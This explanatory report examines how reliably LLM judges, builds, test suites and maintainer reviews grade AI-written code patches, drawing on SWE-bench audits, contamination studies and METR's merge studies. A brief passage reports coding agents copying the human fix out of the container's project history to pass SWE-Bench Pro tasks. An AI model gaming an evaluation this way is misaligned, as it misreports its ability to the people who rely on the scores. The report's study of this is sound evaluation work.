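# LLM judges compared with tests, builds and merged pull requests: how reliably each grades AI work

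## What a grader does and how it can be wrong

A grader assigns a pass, a fail or a score to a finished piece of AI work. It can be a test suite, a person or another AI model. AI companies and researchers use grades to compare models, pick the best of several attempts and train new models. Much of the research concerns computer code, because a computer can run code and check the output. All graders make mistakes, and the kinds of mistakes vary with the type of grader.

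### One patch, four verdicts

Sphinx generates documentation for Python software. A user reported that one of its extensions formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave this report and the source files that needed changing to SWE-Llama, a language model they had trained to edit code. They asked it for a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its version behaves as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first.

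That patch can receive four verdicts:

- The build. A build turns source code into something that runs: it installs the libraries the code needs, compiles the code if the language requires it, and stops with an error if a piece is missing or malformed. SWE-Llama's patch gets through, since the patched program ran and produced documentation.
- The tests. A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code with a known input and compares the output with the expected answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give a simple case: a function that adds one to every number in a list should turn [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. One of Sphinx's tests generates documentation with the setting off, and the patch fails it.
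- A model judge. An LLM judge is a large language model that somebody has asked to grade work. Its prompt contains the task, the patch and an instruction to judge, and it returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Jimenez and colleagues did not put this patch to one. A judge that only read the change might well approve, because the edit sits in the right place and appears to deal with the case the user complained about.
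- A maintainer. A pull request is a patch that its author submits for review before it enters a project's code. A maintainer, who has authority over that code, can refuse it, ask for changes, or merge it, which takes it into the project. To revert is to undo the merge later. Sphinx's maintainers merged the human fix. They never reviewed SWE-Llama's version, and presumably would have sent it back once they ran the tests.

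Builds and tests are objective checks because the verdict comes from running something, not from a model's opinion. Looking up whether a maintainer merged a pull request also counts as objective because it only reads a record, even though the maintainer used judgement in deciding whether to merge. An LLM judge's verdict is an opinion, even though the judge may have tools and may run the code itself. Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted, that they mark one by one. A neutral judge is an LLM judge that did not produce the work, does not know who did, and applies the same rubric to every piece.

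A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself to finish a programming task. SWE-Llama was not an agent in this sense, because it only wrote out a patch. The reference solution, or gold patch, is the known correct patch that comes with a benchmark task. In the Sphinx example, it is the fix that the project's maintainers merged.

Chen and colleagues did much to make running the code the standard way to grade it. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 small problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Earlier work mostly compared a model's code with a reference text, but they found that wrong programs often scored higher on text similarity than right ones. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues applied the method to real projects with SWE-bench. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept 2,294 that maintainers had merged, that resolved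 a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Claude 2, the best model they tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The same year Zheng, Chiang and colleagues popularised the model judge and the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with people's, partly on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and found over 80% agreement, about the level they found between humans. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on that subset because many of its tests were faulty and models had seen solutions in training.

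### Two kinds of error

A false acceptance is a pass for work that is wrong. SWE-Llama's patch, for example, passed the build but was wrong. Unit tests can also accept wrong work. A function that always returned [2, 3, 4] would pass the example test above.

A false rejection occurs when a grader fails correct work. OpenAI describes an example from a task based on pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the reference solution introduces but the task description never mentions. If a correct patch has no function with that name, the import fails before the tests can check what the patch does.

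Suppose a grader marks 100 patches, of which 30 are correct, and gets 10% wrong in each direction:

| | Patch is correct (30) | Patch is wrong (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts (34) | 27 | 7 false acceptances |
| Grader rejects (66) | 3 false rejections | 63 |

The false acceptance rate is 10% (7 of the 70 wrong patches), and the false rejection rate is also 10% (3 of the 30 correct ones). Dividing the same 7 errors by the 34 accepted patches gives 21%, and people casually call both this figure and the false acceptance rate the "error rate". Unless a passage gives another base, false acceptance rates in this report are shares of all wrong work, and false rejection rates are shares of all correct work.

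### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many studies summarize such a table with one number, agreement, which is the share of items on which the grader's verdict matches the true one. In this table, agreement is 27 + 63 out of 100, or 90%.

On a different batch, with 90 correct patches and 10 wrong ones, a grader that accepts everything without checking also scores 90% agreement. It is useless for filtering out wrong patches, because its false acceptance rate is 100%.

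Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance a grader achieves:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement two graders would reach if each assigned its usual share of passes and fails at random. For the grader that accepts everything, $p_e = 1.0 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. For the grader in the table, $p_e = 0.34 \times 0.30 + 0.66 \times 0.70 = 0.564$, and kappa is 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement.

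In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled the same set of answers. For one label, they agreed on a high percentage of answers, but only because all three marked nearly every answer "false". They disagreed about which few answers to mark "true", and kappa was low.

Published gaps between agreement and kappa can reflect more than chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 model judges on the MT-Bench comparisons and report that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. Chance, which is their explanation, accounts for only part of that difference. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), and if they were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The agreement figures leave out every pair that the humans called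 a tie, while kappa appears to include them, which probably explains most of the rest. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is always the right one, the average gap was 10 points, against 39 on MT-Bench.

The other difficulty with kappa is that it changes with the mix of work, even if the grader stays the same. If the grader still makes 10% errors in each direction but only 5 patches in 100 are correct, agreement is still 90%, but kappa drops from 0.77 to 0.43. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa partly for this reason. They prefer to average the share of right work that a grader accepts and the share of wrong work that it rejects, which gives 90% in both cases. In their simulations, choosing by this measure identified the best of three judges for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. When a study reports the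 two error rates separately, readers can work out all of these figures, so reporting both rates is more useful than reporting any single summary.

### How the share of correct work changes the meaning of a pass

Suppose someone uses the 10% grader to decide which patches to keep. If 30 of 100 patches are correct, it accepts 34, of which 27 (79%) are correct. That may be good enough for some purposes.

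When only 5 in 100 patches are correct, most of the patches the grader accepts are wrong. Out of 1,000 patches, 50 are correct and the grader accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones. So 140 patches pass, and only 45 of them, about a third, are correct. The grader's error rates are the same as before, but there are far more wrong patches for it to accept by mistake.

Collot and colleagues give a real case from safety evaluation, where a judge had to flag responses that broke a rule. Of 1,000 responses, 83 broke it. The judge caught 63 of these (76%) and correctly left alone 85% of the 917 harmless ones. But because there were so many more harmless responses, it also flagged 133 of them, and only 32% of its flags were right.

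Scores shift too. If $x$ is the true share of correct work, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate, the share that passes is

$$y = (1 - r)\,x + a\,(1 - x)$$

If a grader wrongly passes 10% of bad work and wrongly fails 10% of good work, an agent that is right 30% of the time scores 34%, and an agent that is right 5% of the time scores 14%. The weaker agent's score is nearly three times its true success rate. The gap between the two agents also shrinks, from 25 points to 20. Collot and colleagues point out that grading errors multiply any true difference by $1 - a - r$, where $a$ and $r$ are the two error rates. Here that factor is 0.8, and a noisier grader would make the agents look even more alike. This assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both agents, which may not hold when one agent's mistakes are subtler than the other's.

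### The reference problem

All of these calculations require knowing which patches are correct. In practice, a researcher picks a grader and treats its verdict as the truth. This is called the reference verdict, and it can also be wrong.

Researchers have used nearly every kind of grader to check the others. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked model judges against unit tests, counting a solution as good if it passed them all and bad otherwise. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, checked tests against people by having maintainers review patches that had already passed SWE-bench's tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, count the fact that maintainers merged the original fixes as evidence that the benchmark's tasks are sound. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's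 judgments with human preferences.

None of these references is free of error. METR also had its maintainers review 47 human patches that the same projects had merged years before, without telling them where the patches came from. They accepted 68%. Some of the rejections were due to the set-up, since the reviewers had no automated checks running and were looking at old versions of the code. They also rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches. Still, these patches pass SWE-bench's tests by construction, so treating the maintainers' second opinion as the truth would mean counting about a third of those passes as mistakes. METR adjusts for this by dividing every model's acceptance rate by 68%.

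The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study in which one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two checks of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and panels of five software engineers found 249.

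A faulty reference can make a perfect grader look unreliable. Suppose the 10% grader in the table above is the reference. It marks 34 patches correct, but a perfect grader accepts only 27 of them, so the perfect grader appears to have a false rejection rate of 21% although it has made no errors. A faulty reference can also hide a grader's errors if both make the same ones. If a judge and a test suite both overlook the case where a setting is off, they agree, and a study that marks one against the other counts this as a success.

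### Repeatability and validity

A grader is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same work, and valid if that verdict is right. Repeatability is much easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right verdict, and people sometimes offer it as evidence that a judge is reliable.

A judge's repeatability is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues ran each judge several times on the same pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest repeatability of the judges they tested this way, at 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest tendency of all 21 judges to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer, its kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was only 0.289. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues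 found that adding worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised from 65% to 77.5% the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. They warned that the more consistent judge might not be more accurate, and left the examples out of their main experiments.

Objective checks can go wrong in the same way. The pylint tests reject a correct patch that lacks `get_annotation` on every run. METR's numbers suggest that maintainers' decisions, by contrast, are not very repeatable, but it is hard to name a better authority on what belongs in their own project.

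### "Does it work" and "is it good enough to keep"

The right verdict also depends on the question being asked. Jiang and colleagues distinguish code functionality (whether the code does what the task requires) from code quality (such as readability and style). Tests mostly check functionality, while maintainers care about both. When METR's reviewers rejected a patch, METR asked them to say whether it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or worked but fell short of the project's standards.

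Jimenez and colleagues read some of the patches by hand and found that the models tended to solve the exact problem with primitive code, ignoring helper functions the project already had, while the human fixes often improved the surrounding structure as well. They concluded that running tests alone does not guarantee reliable code.

The same verdict can be correct for one claim and wrong for another. For example, a patch might fix a bug and pass the tests but copy forty lines that already exist elsewhere in the project. The pass is correct if the claim is that the agent can fix bugs, but it is probably a false acceptance if the claim is that the agent's patches are ready to merge. The error rate a study reports for a test suite therefore depends on which claim is being tested.

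## How builds and test suites grade code, and where they err

Claims that an agent can fix real bugs are usually based on tests, because most projects already have some and they are easy to run. SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it split each merged pull request into changes to the program, which become the reference solution, and changes to the test files, which become the tests that grade every other attempt.

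### One grading run

Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, describe the procedure for their benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 programming languages that earlier benchmarks mostly neglected. Other benchmarks of this type work in much the same way:

1. Restore the repository. The grading software starts a fresh container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the project's libraries installed, and sets the project's code to the version just before the human fix.
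2. Apply the agent's patch, minus any changes the agent made to test files.
3. Add the tests from the original pull request, which the agent has not seen.
4. Build the project, if its language requires that.
5. Run two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests should fail on the old code and pass once somebody has fixed the problem. The pass-to-pass tests worked before and should still work, so they catch patches that repair one thing and break another.
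6. Return a pass if every test on both lists passes, and otherwise a fail.

The benchmark's creators make the two lists in advance. They run the tests on the old code and again with the reference solution applied, then sort each test by how its result changes.

The fresh container matters because an agent with a command line can change more than the project's code. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes the precautions in DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks from the start-up Datacurve. Only the agent's committed changes reach the grading container, so tampering with the test software in the agent's own container has no effect. The report also lists each required test by name, and a test that disappears counts as missing or failed.

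Under the all-or-nothing rule in step 6, one faulty test is enough to reject a correct patch, while a wrong patch passes only if every test misses the mistake. Adding tests therefore tends to reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections, unless someone also runs the new tests on correct solutions that differ from the reference solution.

### What a successful build proves

A successful build shows that the libraries installed and that the compiler, if there is one, found no errors in the code's syntax, names or types. This is stronger evidence in Rust, whose compiler is strict, than in Python, which checks little beyond syntax before a program runs. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that translate programs between languages, found almost no compilation errors when the target was Python.

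Translation is useful for measuring what builds miss because the original program shows what the output should be. In the Python-to-Rust results of *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), the most successful model translated 61.0% of programs correctly. Another 17.4% did not compile, 12.8% compiled and then crashed, and 8.7% ran but gave the wrong output, so about 26% of the programs that compiled were wrong. In the same table, only 36% of a weaker model's programs compiled, and 71% of those were wrong. Code that compiles is therefore much more likely to be correct if it came from the first model.

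Ranking models by build success can also mislead. *RustAssure* (2025) tested translations of C functions into Rust by symbolic execution, which analyses a function using unknowns instead of specific inputs. GPT-4o's translations compiled for 89.8% of functions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's for 48.3%. But where the researchers could compare behaviour, GPT-4o's version was equivalent to the original in 72% of cases and Claude's in 80%. GPT-4o still produced more equivalent translations in total because many more of them compiled.

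Some of these errors have simple causes. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* describes programs in which the model wrote the required function correctly but never called it, so they compile and run but print nothing. The study also found that builds rejected correct code when the model had wrapped it in formatting marks or added a remark such as "here is the solution", which causes a syntax error. For one model, Magicoder, this happened about 5% of the time. A few lines of clean-up code before the build would prevent most of these rejections.

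### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI calls a test narrow when it enforces one way of writing the solution. The pylint task is an example, because its tests import a function that the task description never mentions. VentureBeat reports a similar case from SWE-Bench Pro. The human fix had reorganised a private helper function, which only the project's own code uses. An agent made the ordinary choice to put the same logic directly where the program needed it, and failed because the tests tried to import the helper.

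Other tests check behaviour that the prompt leaves out. OpenAI gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in which a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic missed the root zero. The original pull request fixed this and two other problems, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only the missing root. Models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

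*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much missing information lowers test scores. It adds a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do, to each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of tasks without the specification and about 95% with it. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but the specification still added 6.9 points over giving the model that information alone. The pipeline that produced the specifications had access to the hidden tests and the reference solution, so it could supply requirements missing from the original issue. A precise statement might also help a model reason about a task that was already clear, so not all of the gain is evidence of bad prompts.

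Sometimes a test fails for reasons unrelated to the patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists set-up trouble as one reason valid solutions failed the original SWE-bench. A test may need a sample data file, or fixture, and if the benchmark's builders copy the test without the file, no patch can pass. Libraries also change, so if the grading run downloads the current versions, a patch that passed in March can fail in June. Engineers call this dependency drift. According to *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), several projects now store the libraries with the task so that grading needs no network connection.

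The cheapest way to find such faults is to grade the reference solution. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, did this for all 113 DeepSWE tasks in under an hour, for less than a dollar. Every task failed on the first run because Kim's machine lacked a plugin that the grading software needed. With the plugin installed, four reference solutions still failed their own tests, and they failed again when Kim ran each one alone. The cause could be a broken task, an unreliable test or drift, and Kim left it to the benchmark's makers to determine which. In June, version 1.1 of DeepSWE fixed dependency drift and removed unreliable tests on some tasks. Checks like this can shrink a benchmark. Epoch AI uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

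A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) ran the same test suites repeatedly to record energy use, and found that only 7 of 2,162 project versions (0.32%) were flaky. But the test suite for one of them failed on 5 of 30 runs. At that rate, a benchmark task using that suite would reject one correct patch in six.

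Very small failure rates also add up when a task requires hundreds of tests to pass. If each of 200 tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, a correct patch fails with probability $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. Rerunning failed tests reduces these errors, but it doesn't fix a narrow test, which returns the same wrong result every time.

### Wrong patches that pass

Tests accept wrong work mostly because they omit the inputs that would expose it. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to change how Django starts the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database, passing the password through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches without the conversion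 passed, though they would fail on a numeric password. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so one could argue that a test for them adds an unstated requirement.

Yu and colleagues built a system that looks for gaps in test suites. A language model first writes tests for the parts of the program around the fix that existing tests never run. It then writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests to catch them. Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's own tests, produced by 30 leading agents, and rejected 2,184 of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

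The stronger tests also had faults. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests required details specific to the reference solution. They repaired or removed those tests before the final count. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a bad added test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Even without the 53 tasks, 1,683 patches still fail.

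Ma and colleagues had an auditor model check each of Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches by searching for an input on which the patch and the reference solution behaved differently. After this audit, the share of tasks counted as solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. They describe the drop as 26.8% of passing patches, but it is 26.8% of all 500 tasks and 31.5% of passing patches.

| Re-check of patches that passed SWE-bench Verified | Patches | Rejected |
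|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, an earlier set of added tests | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| Yu and colleagues, without the 53 tasks | 11,041 | 1,683 (15.2%) |
| Yu and colleagues, with the 53 tasks repaired | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 | 134 (31.5%) |

The first three rows concern the same patches, so the rise from 1% to 20% reflects how thoroughly the researchers checked them. The last figure probably overestimates the share of wrong patches, because the audit counted any difference from the reference solution, even on points the issue left open. For agents of this period, 15% to 30% seems a fair estimate.

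These figures are all shares of passing patches. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass, is much higher because strong agents produce few patches that fail. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 75 tasks. If all 75 of those patches were wrong, and the audit was right about the 134 passing patches it judged wrong, the tests accepted 134 of 209 wrong patches, or 64%. Even if only half of the 134 were wrong, the rate would be 47%.

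*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) found the same weakness outside SWE-bench. Of 34 published systems that use language models to translate C into Rust, 11 had runnable releases of both the original C programs and their Rust translations. Hassnain ran each pair on new inputs, compared every output, and counted a difference only where the C language defines what the original program should do. All 11 systems had produced faulty translations, with 160 defects in total. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations, and for 81 of these, the checks had never compared the programs on an input that exposed the defect.

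Researchers have known for years that benchmarks can have too few tests to catch wrong code. EvalPlus, published in 2023, gave the HumanEval problems about 80 times as many tests and showed that the original tests missed errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early review of 251 SWE-bench patches from an agent using GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. It also cites a later study of three agents on SWE-bench Verified, which found that a flaw in the validation procedure had let wrong patches pass. These made up 7.8% of passing patches on average.

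### Solutions the model has already seen

A correct patch can be poor evidence of skill if the model had access to the answer. Benchmark tasks usually come from public projects, so the human fix may be in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination.

OpenAI tested for training-data contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identifier. Older benchmarks have the same problem. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short problems, that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most like the training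 data and those least like it.

Contamination can also help a model pass narrow tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that had never seen Django's release notes could write an equally good fix and fail, so tests like this mostly measure what a model remembers.

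A task can also contain its own answer. In the early review of 251 patches, the issue text contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. SWE-Bench Pro's containers held the project's full history, including the later human fix, and some agents found it and copied it. Datacurve's reviewers saw this in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs they checked for two Claude models, about 1% for Gemini models, and never for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings for this reason. Removing later history from the container, as DeepSWE does, prevents this kind of copying but doesn't stop a model from using what it remembers from training.

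### OpenAI's two audits

In 2026 OpenAI published audits of both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The first, in February, covered 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems: narrow tests in 35.5%, tests of unstated behaviour in 18.8%, and other faults in 5.1%.

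The 59.4% is the share of the 138 audited problems that were flawed, though people sometimes quote it as if it described the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 if none of the others are flawed. The true share is likely to be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Because the audit looked at problems that a model failed, it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct work but poorly suited to finding tests that check too little, since a model tends to pass those.

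If all 82 problems were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0%, so it passed at least seven of them. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the engineers may have judged a few of the problems too harshly.

After this audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined each project several times and could run its tests. They and their supervising researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, engineers formed their own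 view before looking at the filter's analysis, and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The reviews disagreed most about thin tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected, so both counts may again be too low.

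A model that passed every sound task and no others would score between 66% and 73%, depending on the count. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some broken tasks. Thin tests, which are easy to pass, explain only part of this. On the engineers' count, broken tasks contributed at least 14 points to the model's score, but thin tests were the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. The remaining passes were on tasks with strict tests or missing or misleading instructions, where contamination and lucky guesses would help most.

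Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published the findings of both audits without a label for each task. Other researchers therefore cannot drop the broken tasks and recompute old scores. A repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, has since appeared.

### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Two months before OpenAI's second audit, Datacurve released DeepSWE with its own criticism of SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had an LLM judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, the judge disagreed with the tests in about 32% of trials. VentureBeat reported that those tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests.

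Read as error rates among wrong and correct patches, these numbers are inconsistent with the total. If $x$ is the share of patches that are correct, the share of all verdicts that are mistaken would be

$$0.24\,x + 0.085\,(1 - x)$$

which is never more than 24%, whatever $x$ is. But 8.5 and 24 add up to 32.5, which matches the reported total to within rounding. So they are almost certainly shares of all trials.

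The actual error rates must then be higher than the published figures. Suppose the tests passed half of the trials. Subtracting the 8.5% that passed wrongly and adding the 24% that failed wrongly gives 65.5% correct patches and 34.5% incorrect ones. The false rejection rate would be 24 out of 65.5, or 37%, and the false acceptance rate would be 8.5 out of 34.5, or 25%.

There are three reasons to treat these figures with caution. The reference verdicts came from a language model, so some of the disputed verdicts may be the model's mistakes. Datacurve was also promoting a rival benchmark. Finally, the 900 or so trials per benchmark came from only 30 tasks, and one bad test can spoil all 30 trials of its task. Still, OpenAI's later audit, which used people and did not accompany the launch of a competing product, supports the general finding that SWE-Bench Pro's tests were often wrong.

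The low rates for DeepSWE are harder to confirm. Kim found that the reference solutions failed on four of the 113 tasks (3.5%). If those tasks were broken when Datacurve did its audit, their tests would have rejected every correct patch. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, so the two findings are compatible, but the actual false rejection rate could be somewhat higher than the audit suggests.

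### Tests written for observable behaviour

DeepSWE's approach is still sensible. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from merged pull requests, and hand-wrote each task's tests to check what the program does, not how its code is organised. The reference solution is not used in grading.

In the pylint task, the user wanted pyreverse, pylint's diagram tool, to show the type of a parameter declared as `a: str = None`. A behavioural test would run pyreverse on a file with that declaration and look for the type in the diagram, so it would not reject a correct patch for lacking a function called `get_annotation`. Tests of this kind can also reduce false acceptances, because the test writer starts from the request and considers what else should work, such as a parameter with a different type or no default value. Tests in a pull request often cover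 only what its author changed.

The task description still has to specify the behaviour. The pylint user asked for "something like" `a : String`, and a patch that printed `a : str` would arguably satisfy that. The test must accept both, or the prompt must specify one. Behavioural tests also need the right inputs. Hassnain's translators compared what programs did, but missed 81 defective translations because they never ran inputs that would have exposed the faults.

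Writing such tests by hand takes skilled people time, which is one reason DeepSWE has far fewer tasks than the original SWE-bench (113 versus 2,294). Models can write tests faster, but some of those tests are unusable. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 90.0% of 14,320 model-written tests compiled, 80.3% ran successfully, and 72.1% were fit for further analysis. Some of the discarded tests asserted nothing meaningful, so they would pass on almost any program.

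One safeguard is to try each test on a program that ought to fail. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes how Meta did this for ProgramBench. In that benchmark, an agent receives a working program that it can run but not read, and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. A model wrote the tests, and Meta kept a test only if the real program passed it and a dummy program failed it. This removes tests that check nothing, but a test that checks very little, such as whether the program prints something, might still survive.

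Dobrovolskii and colleagues used models to repair existing tests. One model attempts a task, and another studies the attempt to decide whether the agent or the test caused any failure. A third then rewrites the tests or adds a clarification to the prompt. The tasks they selected by difficulty took 4.2 rounds of this on average. Three different judge models had to approve each task, yet when the researchers rechecked 237 approved tasks with 5,688 stored attempts, they had to discard 35 of the tasks. They repaired ambiguous tasks because discarding them all favours small code changes, which are easier to describe and test without ambiguity.

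Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has an agent follow expert recipes to write behavioural tests adapted to each submitted solution. The tests no longer depend on names fixed in advance, so prompts can read like a normal message from a colleague. The verdict still comes from running code, but the check has a weaker claim to objectivity because a model chooses what to run, and two solutions to the same task may face different tests.

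Behavioural tests also deliberately ignore how the code is written, so they cannot catch the duplicated code that a maintainer might refuse.

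## Whether maintainers would merge code that passes the tests

METR has twice compared test results with maintainer-style code review, done by its own researchers in 2025 and by maintainers in 2026. Both times, many patches that passed the tests were not ready to merge.

### A small study in 2025

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, used 18 real issues from two large open-source projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The issues had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests and passed them 38% of the time (±19 points). METR excluded runs in which the agent found the human fix on GitHub.

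The researchers then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues, looking for five kinds of problem. They called a patch mergeable only if it had none of these problems, and no patch met that standard.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
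| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests were much less likely than those that failed to have faults in their core function, but they had the other problems about as often. One of the four passing patches added a function for cutting up text without splitting emoji. It passed a thorough set of 26 test cases, but the agent had ignored an existing helper function in the project, added unnecessary type checks, and done too little on tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes. The average was 26 minutes for the four passing patches, about a third of the time the original work took, and 42 minutes for all 15 patches. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original fixes.

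Only four of the reviewed patches passed the tests. Even if 40% of passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 13% of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the patches and did not review any human patches in the same way, so it is hard to tell how strict they were. Both projects have high standards, and agents may do better in projects that ask for less documentation and testing.

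### The blind review by maintainers

A METR study (2026) by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush fixed most of these problems. They recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx and one from pytest (a tool for testing Python programs). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set.

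The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already done with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The tasks were much smaller than those in the 2025 study, where the human fixes changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 here.

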